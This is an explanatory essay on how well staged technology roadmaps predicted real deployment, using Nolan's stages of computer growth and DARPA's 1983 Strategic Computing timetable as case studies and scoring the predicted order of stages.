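# How well staged technology roadmaps have predicted real deployment

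## What a staged roadmap claims and how to test it

A staged technology forecast describes a technology's future as a sequence of capabilities or uses that ends in a mature form. Companies, governments and researchers have published such forecasts for more than half a century. They cover computers in offices, government services on the web, self-driving cars and, since 2024, AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to pursue a goal over several steps without a person directing each one. Managers set budgets by these forecasts and officials sometimes write rules around them, but few people have checked how often the predicted sequence turns out right.

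The forecasts take two main forms. A *stage model* describes phases that, according to its author, every adopter passes through in a fixed order. It usually has no dates. A *staged roadmap* lists capabilities or uses in the order the forecaster expects them to appear in the world, usually with a year for each. A roadmap can be checked against a single history. Because a stage model covers every adopter, a fair test has to follow the same organisations for several years to see whether they go through the phases in order. A one-off survey is much weaker evidence. Finding many companies in an early phase and few in a late one fits the model, but it would fit equally well if companies went straight to whichever phase suited them and most preferred a cheaper, early one.

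A staged forecast can contain up to four claims: that a stage will arrive, when it will arrive, which stage it will follow, and how widely people will use it. Any of these can be right while the rest are wrong. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) illustrates this with flying cars. A forecast that they would exist by 2010 came true, because engineers had built some by then, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by 2010 failed.

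"Use" needs splitting further, as supermarket self-checkout tills show. *Capability arrival* is the first convincing demonstration that a shopper can scan the goods and pay without a cashier. *Deployment* begins when a shop offers the till to paying customers, outside tests and pilots. The *adoption rate* is the share of supermarket chains that use such tills at all. If 80 chains out of 100 have installed one till each, the adoption rate is 80 percent, though nearly every shopper still queues for a cashier. *Scaling* happens inside a single chain, as it goes from one self-checkout till in one shop to most tills in most shops. Someone who wrote "supermarkets will use self-checkout by 2005" could later pick whichever of these measures made the forecast look most accurate.

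### Scoring the order

The *order score* measures how well a roadmap predicted the order of its stages. It is the number of pairs of stages that arrived in the predicted order minus the number that arrived in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. With *n* stages there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. The score runs from 1, when every pair is right, to −1, when the stages arrive in reverse order. Random guessing averages zero. Statisticians call the score Kendall's tau, after Maurice Kendall, who developed it in 1938.

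Suppose a forecaster predicts that four stages will arrive in the order A, B, C, D, but they arrive in the order B, A, D, C. A and B each come before both C and D, as predicted, so four of the six pairs are right. The other two are wrong because B comes before A and D comes before C. The score is (4 − 2)/6, or about 0.33.

A score of 0.33 on four stages is weak evidence of forecasting skill. Four stages can arrive in 24 orders, and 9 of them would give the forecaster 0.33 or better, so a random ordering would do as well more than a third of the time. Even a perfect score can be luck when the list is short. A random ordering would be perfect one time in six with three stages, one in 24 with four, and one in 120 with five.

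Some stages may not have arrived by the day of the check. Such a stage is later than every stage that has arrived, so those pairs can still be scored. Two stages that are both missing have no order yet, so their pair drops out. Suppose the forecast was again A, B, C, D, and only A and C have arrived. The forecast was right to put A ahead of the other three and C ahead of D, but wrong to put B ahead of C, and the order of B and D is undecided. With four right and one wrong out of five decided pairs, the score is (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6. Including the undecided pair in the total would give 0.5, so anyone who publishes a score should also publish the counts. A pair also drops out if the forecaster placed both stages in the same year, and so gave no order for them, or if both stages arrived together.

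Under this rule, a five-stage roadmap gets a perfect order score of 1 even if only the first stage ever happens, because four pairs are right and the other six are undecided. The score therefore has to be reported with the number of stages that arrived.

A good score can also mean little if the roadmap has *nested stages*, where each later stage includes the earlier one, because their order could hardly fail. For example, if a roadmap predicts self-checkout in one shop, then in ten shops, then in every shop, those stages will happen in that order if they happen at all. Partial nesting also inflates the score, but less obviously. If three of four stages are nested and the fourth belongs to a separate development, three of the six pairs are automatically in the right order, and a forecaster who places the fourth stage at random will still average 0.5.

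Predicting the order in which separate lines of technology will spread is a harder test than predicting the order of stages within one line. Delivery drones and driverless lorries, for example, depend on different engineering, laws and customers, and their definitions don't determine which will spread first. A forecaster who gets several such pairs right has shown some knowledge of the world. If a forecast includes both kinds of pair, only the pairs from separate lines are worth counting.

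### How a forecast escapes testing

Many forecasts cannot be scored, most often because their wording is too vague. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written to help the grant-making foundation decide how far to trust forecasts ten or more years out, compares vague examples with precise ones. A 1977 forecast put the average fuel efficiency of American cars in 2000 at 27 to 29 miles per gallon, which anyone can check. A 1964 forecast predicted a central data storage facility "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The growth of the internet makes that true in different decades depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people. The 1964 forecast came from a study by Gordon and Helmer at the RAND Corporation. Mullins found that the same study predicted, for 1984, a light rocket weapon for soldiers that sounded very much like the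 bazooka, which dates from 1942.

A hit rate can change greatly depending on whether partly realised predictions count, so one figure alone can mislead. Japan's government has run Delphi surveys on future technology every few years since 1970, questioning experts anonymously, showing them the group's answers and then asking again. *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) collects later assessments of the first five rounds. About twenty years after each survey, assessors judged 10 to 28 percent of the topics fully realised, depending on the round, and about 70 percent at least partly realised.

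Authors can also rename stages or add new ones after the fact. If a roadmap predicts stages A, B and C, but an unforeseen stage X appears instead of C, the author can publish a second edition with the stages A, B, X and C. The second edition matches events so far because its author already knew them. Richard Nolan's model of computing in companies grew from four stages to six during the 1970s. A revision like that may well be an honest improvement, but it is still a new forecast. A fair test scores the first published version and treats each later version as a forecast made on the day it came out.

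Moving the dates works in much the same way. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, projected that the number of components on a chip would double every year. The Computer History Museum's *1965* recounts that in 1975 he slowed the future rate to a doubling every two years. He made the change publicly, and the original projection had held up until then. Over ten years, doubling every year multiplies the count by 1,024, while doubling every two years multiplies it by 32. People who say that "Moore's law" held for half a century are judging the revised projection.

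Few forecasters hold themselves to their original dates, but the investment firm Air Street Capital does. Its annual State of AI Report closes with predictions for the next twelve months. In 2023 the team predicted that some group would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model. A year later they graded it a miss, and although it has since come true, they still defend grading by the original deadline. State of AI Report lists 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 forecasts the team has made and graded itself. The success rate is 48 percent if only full hits count and 57 percent with half credit for partial hits.

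Some forecasts are hard to test because they bring about what they predict. The semiconductor industry is the standard example. Intel could not shrink its transistors on schedule unless other companies had new materials and manufacturing equipment ready in time. Moore and close associates therefore promoted Moore's law throughout the industry and helped to establish shared roadmaps. The American industry produced a national roadmap in 1994, and an international one replaced it after 1998. Suppliers could see from these roadmaps what they had to deliver and by when, so the forecast became a work schedule.

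Mollick (2006), in *Establishing Moore's Law*, traces how the law became a self-fulfilling prophecy, and IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* calls it "an ongoing act of creation by engineers" with nothing inevitable about it. But the chip-industry executive Walden Rhines, cited in Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*, points out that the cost of a switch fell along the same learning curve from vacuum tubes to single transistors to integrated circuits. On that view, the trend is older than the roadmaps and would have continued without them. Rhines may well be right about cost, but a learning curve relates cost to cumulative production, not to time, so it doesn't explain why each generation of chips came out in roughly the year the industry had agreed on.

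The chip roadmaps are good evidence that an industry can coordinate around a published sequence, but much weaker evidence that anyone can foresee a sequence that nobody is steering. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) argues that a forecast can succeed without being accurate. That seems fair for a planning document, but an outsider deciding whether to hire, invest or legislate based on a roadmap needs it to be accurate.

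### What the large retrospective studies measured

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) evaluated about 300 technology forecasts in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. They counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 had to come true between 1997 and 2003. About 38 to 39 percent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14 percent of longer ones. They also found that experts did best at predicting whether an event would happen, while quantitative methods did best at predicting when, which is a good reason to keep those two questions separate.

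Mullins, a co-author of that paper, repeated the exercise for Open Philanthropy with forecasts of ten years or more, taken from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. Researchers could establish the outcomes of 435 of the 761 forecasts. Of these, 152 (35 percent) came true on time, including 47 of 128 technology forecasts. Mullins estimated that a random guess would succeed 21 percent of the time, so the forecasters had some skill, though not a great deal. After Mullins set aside 12 outliers, 236 of the remaining 423 forecasts had come true at some point, 84 of them on the wrong date. Unlike in the earlier study, accuracy did not fall as forecasts looked further ahead, with success rates of 33 to 36 percent at every horizon. It is hard to say which study is the better guide on that point.

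Kott and Perconti (2018) report a much higher figure in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They collected 81 statements about the military technology of 2020 from five 1990s sources, one of them a novel, and had ten senior US Army scientists score each from 0 to 1. The average was 0.76. The scoring was more generous than in the other studies. A technology counted if, by 2020, a tested prototype existed anywhere in the world, someone sold it, or any army used it, even experimentally. Kott and Perconti deliberately left out how widely it was fielded, because armies often wait for a war before they buy. The 0.76 therefore measures whether capabilities arrived, not whether they were deployed or scaled up.

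Accuracy also varies by subject. Kott and Perconti's forecasts about sensing, computing and communication averaged 0.87, against 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and other physical systems. Albright (2002) found a similar gap in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, where a panel judged fewer than half of 100 forecasts from 1967 to be good and timely, but about 80 percent of those on computers and communication. Forecasts about software may therefore be more accurate, at least about what will become possible.

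Forecasts appear to be less accurate about when a technology will be used than about when it will become possible. HSE University's *HSE Experts Reveal Low Accuracy of Technology Forecasts in Transportation* summarises a 2026 study of Japanese expert surveys on transport. The study covered 647 observations on 167 topics and put accuracy at about 25 percent. The experts did worst on technologies in mid-development, at first practical use or early improvement, and much better on early research and late, large-scale adoption. Alexey Sukharev, one of the researchers, suggests that many technologies fail in mid-development for economic reasons, and that experts struggle to tell which of several similar solutions will succeed commercially.

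None of these studies scored whether stages arrived in the predicted order, and their hit rates don't measure it. Suppose a forecaster in 1980 put stage A in 1998 and stage B in 2002. Under the 30 percent rule, both count as hits if A arrives in 2003 and B in 1996, although the order is backwards. If instead every stage arrives ten years late, the forecaster may score no hits and still have the order right. Kott and Perconti's collection can't be scored for order because nearly all of its statements share the date 2020. Mullins's collection could be, because the researchers recorded when each event happened as well as whether it did, and Open Philanthropy has published the spreadsheets.

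## Nolan's stages of computer growth in companies, 1973–1984

In 1973, Richard Nolan of Harvard Business School published a model in which organisations learn to use computers in the same four stages. The model gives no dates. Its main claim is about order, which the large retrospective studies did not test. The model became the best-known account of how computing grows inside organisations, and researchers spent the next decade testing it.

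### From three budgets to four stages

King and Kraemer (1984), in *Evolution and organizational information systems*, reconstruct how Nolan arrived at the stages. He talked to managers at three firms and plotted each firm's computing spending over time. Spending seemed to follow a stretched S, with slow growth, then a steep rise, then a flattening. Nolan then assumed that the computing budget can stand in for almost everything else that matters, including a firm's strategy, sales, management practices and technology. He also assumed that the bends in the curve mark when a firm passes from one stage to the next, so that three bends give four stages. Finally, he assumed that each stage has its own way of planning, organising and controlling computing.

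In the first stage, *initiation*, a firm buys a computer for some basic need and spending grows slowly. David Robinson, of Nolan's consultancy Nolan, Norton & Company, described how this usually happened in a talk to British computing managers, printed in the Butler Cox Foundation's *Management Conference Transcript* (1979). In about 80 percent of the consultancy's client companies the accounting department got the computer, and about 80 percent of those departments used it first for payroll. The payroll system usually worked, so within one to three years other departments wanted systems too.

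In the *contagion* stage, marketing, manufacturing and distribution all get systems, with top management's encouragement and no enforced standards. Robinson put budget growth in this stage at 20 to 40 percent a year, for three to eight years. The programmers are still learning and build systems that are hard to maintain. By the end of the stage, maintenance can take 80 percent of the effort available for development. A manager who asks for a simple report on the status of orders may be told it will take a year and cost $100,000.

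In the *control* stage, top management sees costs rising and cannot tell what it is getting for the money, so the firm centralises computing, sets standards and starts charging departments for the computing they use. The controls often go too far, and some companies fired the head of data processing (the period's term for business computing) at this point. In the last stage, *integration*, managers refine the controls, users know what to ask for, and the firm weighs costs against benefits before it builds anything. Spending grows slowly, and each new investment brings a larger benefit than before.

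Nolan wrote in 1973 that no organisation had yet reached integration, the fourth stage, though some soon would. The first three stages therefore described what had already happened at the three firms, and only the fourth was a forecast. Robinson recalled that at the time Nolan would talk through the first three stages and then get past the fourth as fast as possible, "because we did not know what it was".

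### The costs that did not level off

The forecast's one testable prediction was that an organisation's computing costs would grow more slowly as it reached the fourth stage. In 1974 Nolan and Cyrus Gibson published a version for managers in the *Harvard Business Review*, where they renamed the fourth stage "maturity" and said that some organisations had already reached it.

By 1979 Nolan had to acknowledge that costs were still rising rapidly, which he attributed to new technology and the experience organisations had gained in the meantime. He also published a six-stage model, which he had sketched in a book two years earlier. The fourth stage was integration again, *data administration* became the fifth, and maturity moved to sixth. The new stages were based on a shift from managing computers to managing data. Database systems, which keep a company's data in one organised store for many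 other programs to use, had made this shift possible.

The change to the fourth stage matters more for judging the forecast than the extra stages, which attracted most of the attention. Nolan described the fourth stage in 1973 as the one in which spending slows, but in 1979 as one in which spending rises fast. Robinson told the Butler Cox Foundation conference that it began with a return to growth of 20 to 40 percent a year. A company whose budget rose sharply after its period of control would therefore have been evidence against the first version and for the second. Nolan also changed the measure from the computing budget to the growth of that budget relative to the growth of sales.

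King and Kraemer called the revision "merely a rewrite of the premises to accommodate a change in the conclusions". They argued that Nolan drew the stages from a curve and predicted how the curve would end. When it ended differently, he kept the stages, added more and continued making predictions. If the original assumptions were wrong, the later predictions need some other support. Nolan added the stages openly, but he still claimed to have a proven theory.

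Nolan's revision was not pure hindsight, because Gibson and Nolan had written in 1974 that new technology, database systems in particular, would start new S-curves. Strassmann (1976), in *Stages of growth*, also drew a second S-curve for database technology above the first to show what follows maturity. But a forecaster who can add a curve for each new technology can match any budget history after the fact. To be testable, the claim would need to specify when the next curve will start or how high it will go.

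Strassmann also offered a simpler account of the S shape. A company's computing budget is the sum of many separate projects, each with its own small learning curve. Once a project is running, it costs at least as much each year as it did during development, so it adds permanently to the budget. The total climbs when a company starts projects in quick succession and flattens when it starts fewer. On this account a flat stretch means only that the company has run out of worthwhile projects for the moment, or that management has become stricter about approving them. Nothing prevents spending from rising again when cheaper technology makes more projects worthwhile. That seems to me<br>

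a better explanation of the 1970s than a fixed sequence of stages.

Nolan's 1979 article also predicted that the growth that came with data administration would subside within two to five years, between 1981 and 1984. In 1984, King and Kraemer thought it was too early to judge this prediction. By then another wave of growth had already started. Rockart and Flannery (1981), in *The Management of End User Computing*, studied a large manufacturer of information products, which they called APEX, where employees outside the computing department increasingly ran their own programs. The company's total computing budget was growing by 10 percent a year, but this use was growing by almost 25 percent a year and had gone from nothing to a quarter of operating costs in about a decade.

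### What the tests found

Nolan and his consultancy said they had plenty of evidence. Robinson cited detailed work in more than 50 large organisations, and an IBM analysis of about 6,000 customers that he said had validated both the four-stage and the six-stage versions. The two versions differ on spending in the fourth stage, so data that fit both cannot have tested that point. King and Kraemer add that Nolan's 1979 article mentioned such studies without giving data or references.

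Independent researchers first tested Nolan's S-curve of computing spending. In 1977 Lucas and Sutton examined the computing budgets of California counties and found that spending tended to grow in a straight line. King and Kraemer report that other factors explained the pattern better than Nolan's stages did. This is stronger evidence against the S-curve as a general law than against the model as a description of companies, because Strassmann had noted in 1976 that many government agencies had no money for new investment and that their computing budgets barely kept up with inflation.

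Goldstein and McCririck (1981), in *The Stage Hypothesis and Data Administration*, surveyed a broader group of 273 large Canadian organisations. Nolan's model implied that more mature computing departments would be more likely to have a formal data administration function, but the survey found that they were not. Its measures of maturity were also too weakly correlated to count as aspects of one thing. This second result is more damaging to the model, because an organisation that is advanced on one measure and backward on another may not be in any single stage.

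Robinson's partial reply was that the consultancy tracked a company's systems, technical resources, management controls and users separately, and did not expect them to advance together. This approach is realistic and probably useful to a consultant diagnosing one company, but it gives up much of the original claim, because a company with its systems in stage three and its users in stage one does not fit on a single curve.

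Drury (1983), in *An Empirical Assessment of the Stages of DP Growth*, tested the benchmarks Nolan had prescribed for identifying a company's stage. The full set of benchmarks for each stage did not validate the model, although individual benchmarks were related to particular management issues. Mahmood and Becker (1985), in *Effect of Organizational Maturity on End-Users' Satisfaction with Information Systems*, got a more favourable result. They found a significant relationship between Nolan's measures of maturity and users' satisfaction with their systems, though the individual measures were weak predictors.

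Kraemer and King asked whether the policies of Nolan's later stages helped. In *Computing policies and problems* (1981) they compared 40 American cities with 16 cities in nine other countries. They surveyed 481 officials in the American cities by questionnaire, interviewed 134 officials in the others, and asked the computing managers about policies and equipment. American cities with committees to set priorities, more training and more user involvement tended to have more trouble with computing. The pattern abroad was mixed, because small cities that shared a computing centre had plenty of trouble but few such policies.

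These results come from a single point in time, and the researchers thought it more likely that problems had led cities to adopt the policies than that the policies had caused the problems. Still, the policies had not made the problems go away, which is hard to reconcile with a last stage in which a company has learned to manage computing well. Kraemer and King proposed three stages of their own, the last of which they called "competition and regulation", with departments fighting over scarce staff and machine time.

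In *A critique of the stage hypothesis* (1984), Benbasat and colleagues reviewed seven empirical studies from the previous six years and concluded that together they cast "considerable doubt" on Nolan's model as an explanation of how computing grows in organisations.

### Whether a company can skip a stage

Most of these tests were one-off surveys, so they are weak evidence about the order of the stages. The order also predicts less than it seems to. Of the six pairs of stages, three are settled because initiation comes first by definition, and a fourth because integration consists of refining existing controls. The other two pairs require contagion, the uncontrolled boom in computing, to come before control and integration. A company that controlled its computing from the start and never had that boom would break the sequence.

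Robinson said in 1979 that companies could not skip a stage. He also said that more of them were using project management and other prudent techniques during the second stage, so contagion and control were already becoming harder to tell apart. Strassmann had pointed out in 1976 that companies could jump ahead by buying ready-made software. When a delegate in Birmingham raised the same point, Robinson answered that bought software still needs maintenance, and that a company might reach the third stage faster but regret it.

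Kaye and Little (1999), in *Non-linear and Dysfunctional Development Path of Information and Communication Technology*, argue that Nolan's sequence may fit large American companies that started using computers early. Later adopters, often small firms, began with packaged software or personal computers and did not need to repeat the earlier steps. Kaye and Little also report that the stages are recognisable as categories, but that a company's stage does not correlate with the age of its computing department. If every company moved through the stages in order, those with older departments should generally be further along, unless companies move at very different speeds.

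A weaker version of the claim is better supported: organisations can skip old machines but still have to learn how to manage new ones. After German reunification, companies in the east skipped decades of older technology and rushed to buy up-to-date systems, often with little planning. Many were disappointed and asked for help. Marble, in *A Stage-Theoretic Approach to Information Systems Planning*, saw Nolan's principles at work there.

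### Why managers kept using it

Rockart and Flannery gave the usual defence of the model, that it "rang true to practitioners" despite a small initial research base and "academic jeers". Practitioners used it to describe where their organisations stood and to plan. Rockart and Flannery applied the four stages to the new wave of computing outside the computing department, and hoped that companies could anticipate the clampdown and soften it. They thought less of the six-stage version, and agreed that critics were right to question whether the two extra stages were useful. King and Kraemer also saw value in the framework, despite its faults as a theory, because it followed computing over many years and took in the rest of the organisation.

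The model was also useful to managers of computing departments. A manager whose budget had doubled in three years and whose users were angry could use it to tell the board that this was a normal phase and a better one would follow. Robinson said that computing departments often saw the consultants as a threat at first, but came to accept them once they had explained to top management why the department worked as it did. The model could help managers in these ways even if its fourth stage was wrong. Managers recognised the first three stages from their own experience, which probably made them more willing to believe the rest.

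Andrew Friedman's 1994 paper, as summarised by Kaye and Little, gives four reasons why the model survived. It was the only explicit model of how the computing function develops, its hypotheses were clear and testable, managers could use it to decide what to do, and it summed up the experience of some organisations. Watkins, in *Analysing Stages of IT Development*, lists half a dozen later groups of authors who built their own models on Nolan's. The stage models of online public services that appeared around 2000 took the same form.

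## Expert systems and the 1983 DARPA timetable

Nolan put no dates on his stages. In October 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative research for the US military, published a roadmap with a date for almost every step. *Strategic Computing* (1983) proposed a ten-year programme to build machines that could see, follow speech, understand English and reason as specialists do. It set goals for the fiscal years 1986 to 1993 and named three military systems to demonstrate the results: a driverless reconnaissance vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a planning system for the commander of an aircraft-carrier group. All three needed expert systems, which are programs that apply rules obtained from human specialists.

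Vision, speech and language were largely separate lines of research. Unlike Nolan's model, the plan can therefore be used to check whether forecasters can put unrelated developments in the right order.

### How an expert system works

An expert system has two parts. The *knowledge base* holds facts and rules that come from specialists, and the *inference engine* is the program that applies them. Suppose a garage wants to capture what its best mechanic knows about cars that won't start. The mechanic's rules might include these:

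- If the engine does not turn and the headlights are dim, then the battery is flat.
- If the battery is flat and more than five years old, then replace it.
- If the battery is flat and newer than that, then recharge it and test the alternator.

A trainee types in that the engine does not turn, the headlights are dim and the battery is seven years old. The inference engine finds that the first rule matches and adds "the battery is flat" to its list of facts. Now the second rule matches too, and the program recommends a new battery. Programmers call this forward chaining. In backward chaining, the inference engine starts from a possible conclusion, such as "replace the battery", and looks for facts that would support it, asking the trainee for any that are missing. In both cases the trainee can see the reasoning, because the program can list the rules it used.

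The idea of expert systems came out of Stanford University in the 1960s. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history with the same title as DARPA's plan, describes how Edward Feigenbaum's team asked a geneticist and a chemist how they worked out a molecule's structure from instrument readings. The team turned the answers into rules for a program called DENDRAL, which is often counted as the first expert system. Feigenbaum concluded that a program's success depended above all on how much good knowledge it held.

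An inference engine contains no rules about a particular subject, so a programmer can replace one set of rules with another. Stanford researchers removed the medical rules from MYCIN, a system for medical diagnosis, and kept the rest as a *shell* for building other expert systems.

Writing the rules was the laborious part. MYCIN's 475 rules took 20 person-years, or roughly two weeks of work per rule. At that rate, a 30,000-rule system of the kind DARPA wanted would have taken more than 1,200 person-years. The rules were also hard to correct. *Advanced Information Systems* recounts that MYCIN worked well when its rules were complete and correct, but that a doctor who suspected a mistake had trouble finding the rule responsible. Developers built a second expert system, TEIRESIAS, to help find such rules.

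### Why 1983 seemed the moment

AI research had already lost American government money twice after disappointing results. The government stopped funding machine translation in 1966, and in the mid-1970s DARPA dropped a speech programme after five years because no machine could follow human speech in anything like real time. Expert systems looked safer because they had paying customers. In 1980 John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University delivered XCON to the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation, which used it to configure machines for each customer's order. By the middle of the decade the company estimated that XCON saved it $40 million a year. A month before DARPA's plan came out, the CBS Evening News reported that PROSPECTOR, an expert system that held the knowledge of nine geologists, had helped a company find molybdenum in Washington State.

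DARPA also argued that commanders could adapt much faster if a system's behaviour depended on rules that people could read and change. Its example was a recent conflict in which one side had a radar that tracked aircraft automatically. The other side, which owned the same radar, sent its aircraft over the horizon in groups of four that suddenly split in four directions. The radar jittered around the middle of the group until it lost all of them. The fix was logically simple, but programmers at home had to write and test it before it could be flown out, which took several days even in a rush.

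The necessary computing power also seemed within reach. Chips now held hundreds of thousands of transistors, and researchers had workable designs for computers with many processors running at once. Expert systems needed the extra speed. A typical one had about 2,000 rules and ran 50 to 100 rules a second, but DARPA wanted 12,000.

Politics shaped the dates as much as engineering did. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's main computing office, wanted to build a broad base of technology and see what it made possible, because he thought research was too unpredictable for a detailed schedule. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, believed Congress would never pay for something so vague, and insisted on specific military systems with target dates. The plan included Cooper's dates, and Congress funded it. By 1993, according to Roland and Shiman, DARPA had spent just over $1 billion on it.

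### The goals and what became of them

The table shortens the goals that DARPA set for each line and gives the earliest reasonable date on which someone met them.

| Line | Goal | Planned | Met | By what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 100 words from one known speaker in a noisy cockpit | 1986 | Unclear | |
| Speech | Sentences from a 1,000-word vocabulary, adapting to the speaker, in a quiet room | 1988 | By 1987 | Carnegie Mellon's speech system |
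| Speech | 200 words from any speaker in a noisy cockpit | 1989 | Unclear | |
| Speech | Sentences from a 10,000-word vocabulary, any speaker, moderate noise | 1992 | About 1993 | Systems running at the programme's end |
| Language | Typed commands and questions to a database | 1986 | 1986 | IRUS, built by the research firm BBN for the Navy |
| Language | Paragraph-length intelligence reports on air threats | 1988 | By 1993 | Text systems for narrow military subjects |
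| Language | A planning assistant that converses about a task | 1990 | By 1993 | Navy planning systems, within their subject |
| Language | Planning support and "substantive understanding" of streams of text | 1993 | About 1993 or about 2023 | Narrow military systems, or large language models |
| Vision | Simple terrain with crude objects | 1986 | 1987 | DARPA's driverless vehicle |
| Vision | Landmarks matched to a map in simple terrain | 1988 | Partly, 1987 | The same vehicle |
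| Vision | Landmarks and obstacles in complex terrain | 1990 | 2005 at the earliest | Vehicles in DARPA's desert race |
| Vision | Reconnaissance in a changing environment | 1992 | 2007 at the earliest | Vehicles driving among moving traffic in DARPA's urban race |
| Expert systems | 30,000 rules at 12,000 a second, up to five times faster than real time | During the programme | Not by 1993 | |

The "by 1993" entries are based on Roland and Shiman's judgement that speech and language met or exceeded the 1983 goals. The cockpit goals are harder to date, partly because the pilot's assistant they were meant for never entered service. The dates after 2000 are rough, and those for vision are generous because the 1990 goal called for recognising landmarks, while the 2005 vehicles found their position mainly by satellite.

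Speech recognition came closest to the timetable. According to an account of the programme by the Good Science Project, an American science-policy group, by 1987 Carnegie Mellon had a system that recognised 1,000 words in real time with more than 90 percent accuracy. DARPA had scheduled this for 1988.

DARPA could hardly get the order of goals wrong within a single line of development, because most later goals included the earlier ones. A system that recognises 10,000 words from any speaker can also recognise 1,000 words from a speaker it has adapted to, and a vehicle that can handle complex terrain can handle simple terrain. Speech had two strands, one for cockpits and one for quieter command rooms, but each progressed from easier to harder goals.

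The accuracy of DARPA's dates varied by capability. DARPA scheduled speech systems with a 10,000-word vocabulary and battlefield reconnaissance for 1992, and understanding streams of text for 1993. Speech arrived within about a year of its date, while reconnaissance came at least 15 years late. The text goal was met on time if handling naval messages counts as "substantive understanding", but 30 years late if the term means understanding text on almost any subject.

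Even so, the order score is respectable. Seven goals have dates firm enough to put in order: the two command-room goals for speech, the first and last for language, and all but the second for vision. Among pairs from different lines, excluding ties, 12 came in the predicted order and one did not, for a score of (12 − 1)/13, or about 0.85. That assumes the text goal was not met until large language models. With the earlier date, the score falls to (9 − 3)/12, or 0.5.

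Most of the correct pairs compare an easy goal from the 1980s with a hard one from the 1990s, and almost any informed forecaster would have put those in the right order. The one pair that is wrong on both readings matters more. DARPA expected vehicles to handle complex terrain two years before machines could recognise 10,000 spoken words, but speech recognition came first by at least 12 years. The order score counts that as one wrong pair, just as it would if speech recognition had come first by a month.

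### Why speech kept to schedule and vision did not

DARPA's planners thought computer vision was limited mainly by computing power. They described a university robot that needed 15 minutes of computing for each metre it moved down a corridor, and estimated that the driverless vehicle would eventually need a trillion operations a second. They expected parallel computers to supply that speed, and the hardware did advance roughly as they had hoped.

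Speech recognition could use the extra speed because researchers already had a method that improved with more computing and more recorded speech. DARPA's researchers divided spoken English into 48 sounds plus silence. A program learned from recordings how likely each sound was to produce a given stretch of signal. It also used statistics on which words tend to follow each other. Neither step required the program to know what the words meant. For example, "right" and "write" sound identical, but people often say "turn right" and hardly ever "turn write", so the program could choose correctly.

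Computer vision had no comparable method. David Marr's book *Vision* (1982) had persuaded many researchers that a computer with enough processing power could understand a scene from cues such as edges, shading and texture. Roland and Shiman found that vision benefited least from faster machines of all the areas of AI research. Computers could process the images, but nobody had an algorithm that interpreted them nearly as quickly and accurately as a person.

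Engineers on the driverless vehicle found every day that a change in the light, the shadows or the state of the road could make it behave quite differently, and each new condition seemed to need its own algorithm. According to the Good Science Project, the obstacle-avoidance program used for one demonstration worked on the test road but could not have handled a parking lot.

To set the vehicle's targets, Clinton Kelly, who oversaw the three military systems, and Ronald Ohlander, who managed AI research, asked experienced vision researchers what would be feasible and by when. Kelly found the answers too cautious and "sort of added twenty percent to them". When the researchers objected, the two sides compromised. In 1987 a revised plan dropped reconnaissance in a changing environment from the goals for 1993.

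The difference may have been hard to foresee in 1983. DARPA had withdrawn its support for speech in 1976 because progress seemed too slow, while its vision programme had run without a break since the mid-1970s. Someone who ranked the lines by their recent record might well have put speech last.

### The parts that did not connect

DARPA's three military systems each needed several lines of research to succeed, so their dates were much less likely to hold than the date of any single goal. If four lines each have a 60 percent chance of being on time, and their delays are independent, the chance that all four are on time is 0.6⁴, or about 13 percent. Delays are rarely independent, so the real chance would probably be higher, but the system still cannot arrive before the slowest line is finished.

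Expert systems were one of the parts of the timetable that progressed slowly. DARPA wanted a general-purpose shell that could work with a pilot's rules or an admiral's, so that it would not need a new system for every task. In 1984 it hired two start-ups near Stanford, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to develop one shell each. The shells had to reason with uncertain information, explain their conclusions, help experts enter their knowledge, and let several expert systems work together on one problem. Researchers had worked on most of these abilities before, but nobody had combined them all in one program.

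Teknowledge delivered its shell late and incomplete, and could not sell it. IntelliCorp built a prototype with many of the required features, but its research leader left in 1987, and the remaining researchers worked on separate parts that did not fit together. Both firms went back to custom work, and the contractors for DARPA's military systems had to rely on software written for each task.

Jack Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office that year, had expected something like this. He had argued that expert systems worked because clever programmers tailored them to narrow problems, and that AI researchers had found no general principles to build into a universal shell. He told both companies not to expect more money for their shells after their current contracts. Because he cut the funding short, we can't tell from the contracts whether he was right. Still, both companies had strong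 commercial reasons to finish a general shell on their own, and neither did.

Frederick Hayes-Roth, who had led Teknowledge's project, also lowered his expectations. In a 1987 article he wrote of practical systems with 10,000 rules or more and a hundredfold increase in speed. When he revised the article for 1992, he did not predict any speeds. A year later he wrote that the current generation of expert systems "had no hope" of producing a robust and general human-like intelligence.

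The hardware did much better. DARPA helped bring the Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of simple processors, from the laboratory into use. It also paid for MOSIS, a service through which university researchers could have their own chip designs made. As the AI goals slipped, the agency shifted more effort to fast computers for numerical work, and the programme ended quietly in June 1993.

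Roland and Shiman also blame management. They count at least eight attempts to impose a plan on the programme. Kahn, Cooper and the official meant to carry out their plan all left within months of each other in 1985, and budget cuts followed. Better management might have integrated more of the components, but it could not have integrated a general-purpose shell, because none existed. Carnegie Mellon's researchers eventually used a commercial laptop, unrelated to the programme, to run one of their later driverless vehicles on the road.

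### From the pilot's assistant to the Navy's planning room

The pilot's assistant shows how far a project could get before the missing parts stopped it. The design called for five expert systems to plan the mission, monitor the aircraft, assess the situation, suggest tactics and communicate with the pilot. In March 1988 Lockheed demonstrated its version in a simulated cockpit. The software dealt with a stuck fuel valve, replanned the mission when circumstances changed, advised the pilot on how to evade an attack and released flares. It needed 180 minutes to compute 30 minutes of flight, a sixth of the required speed.

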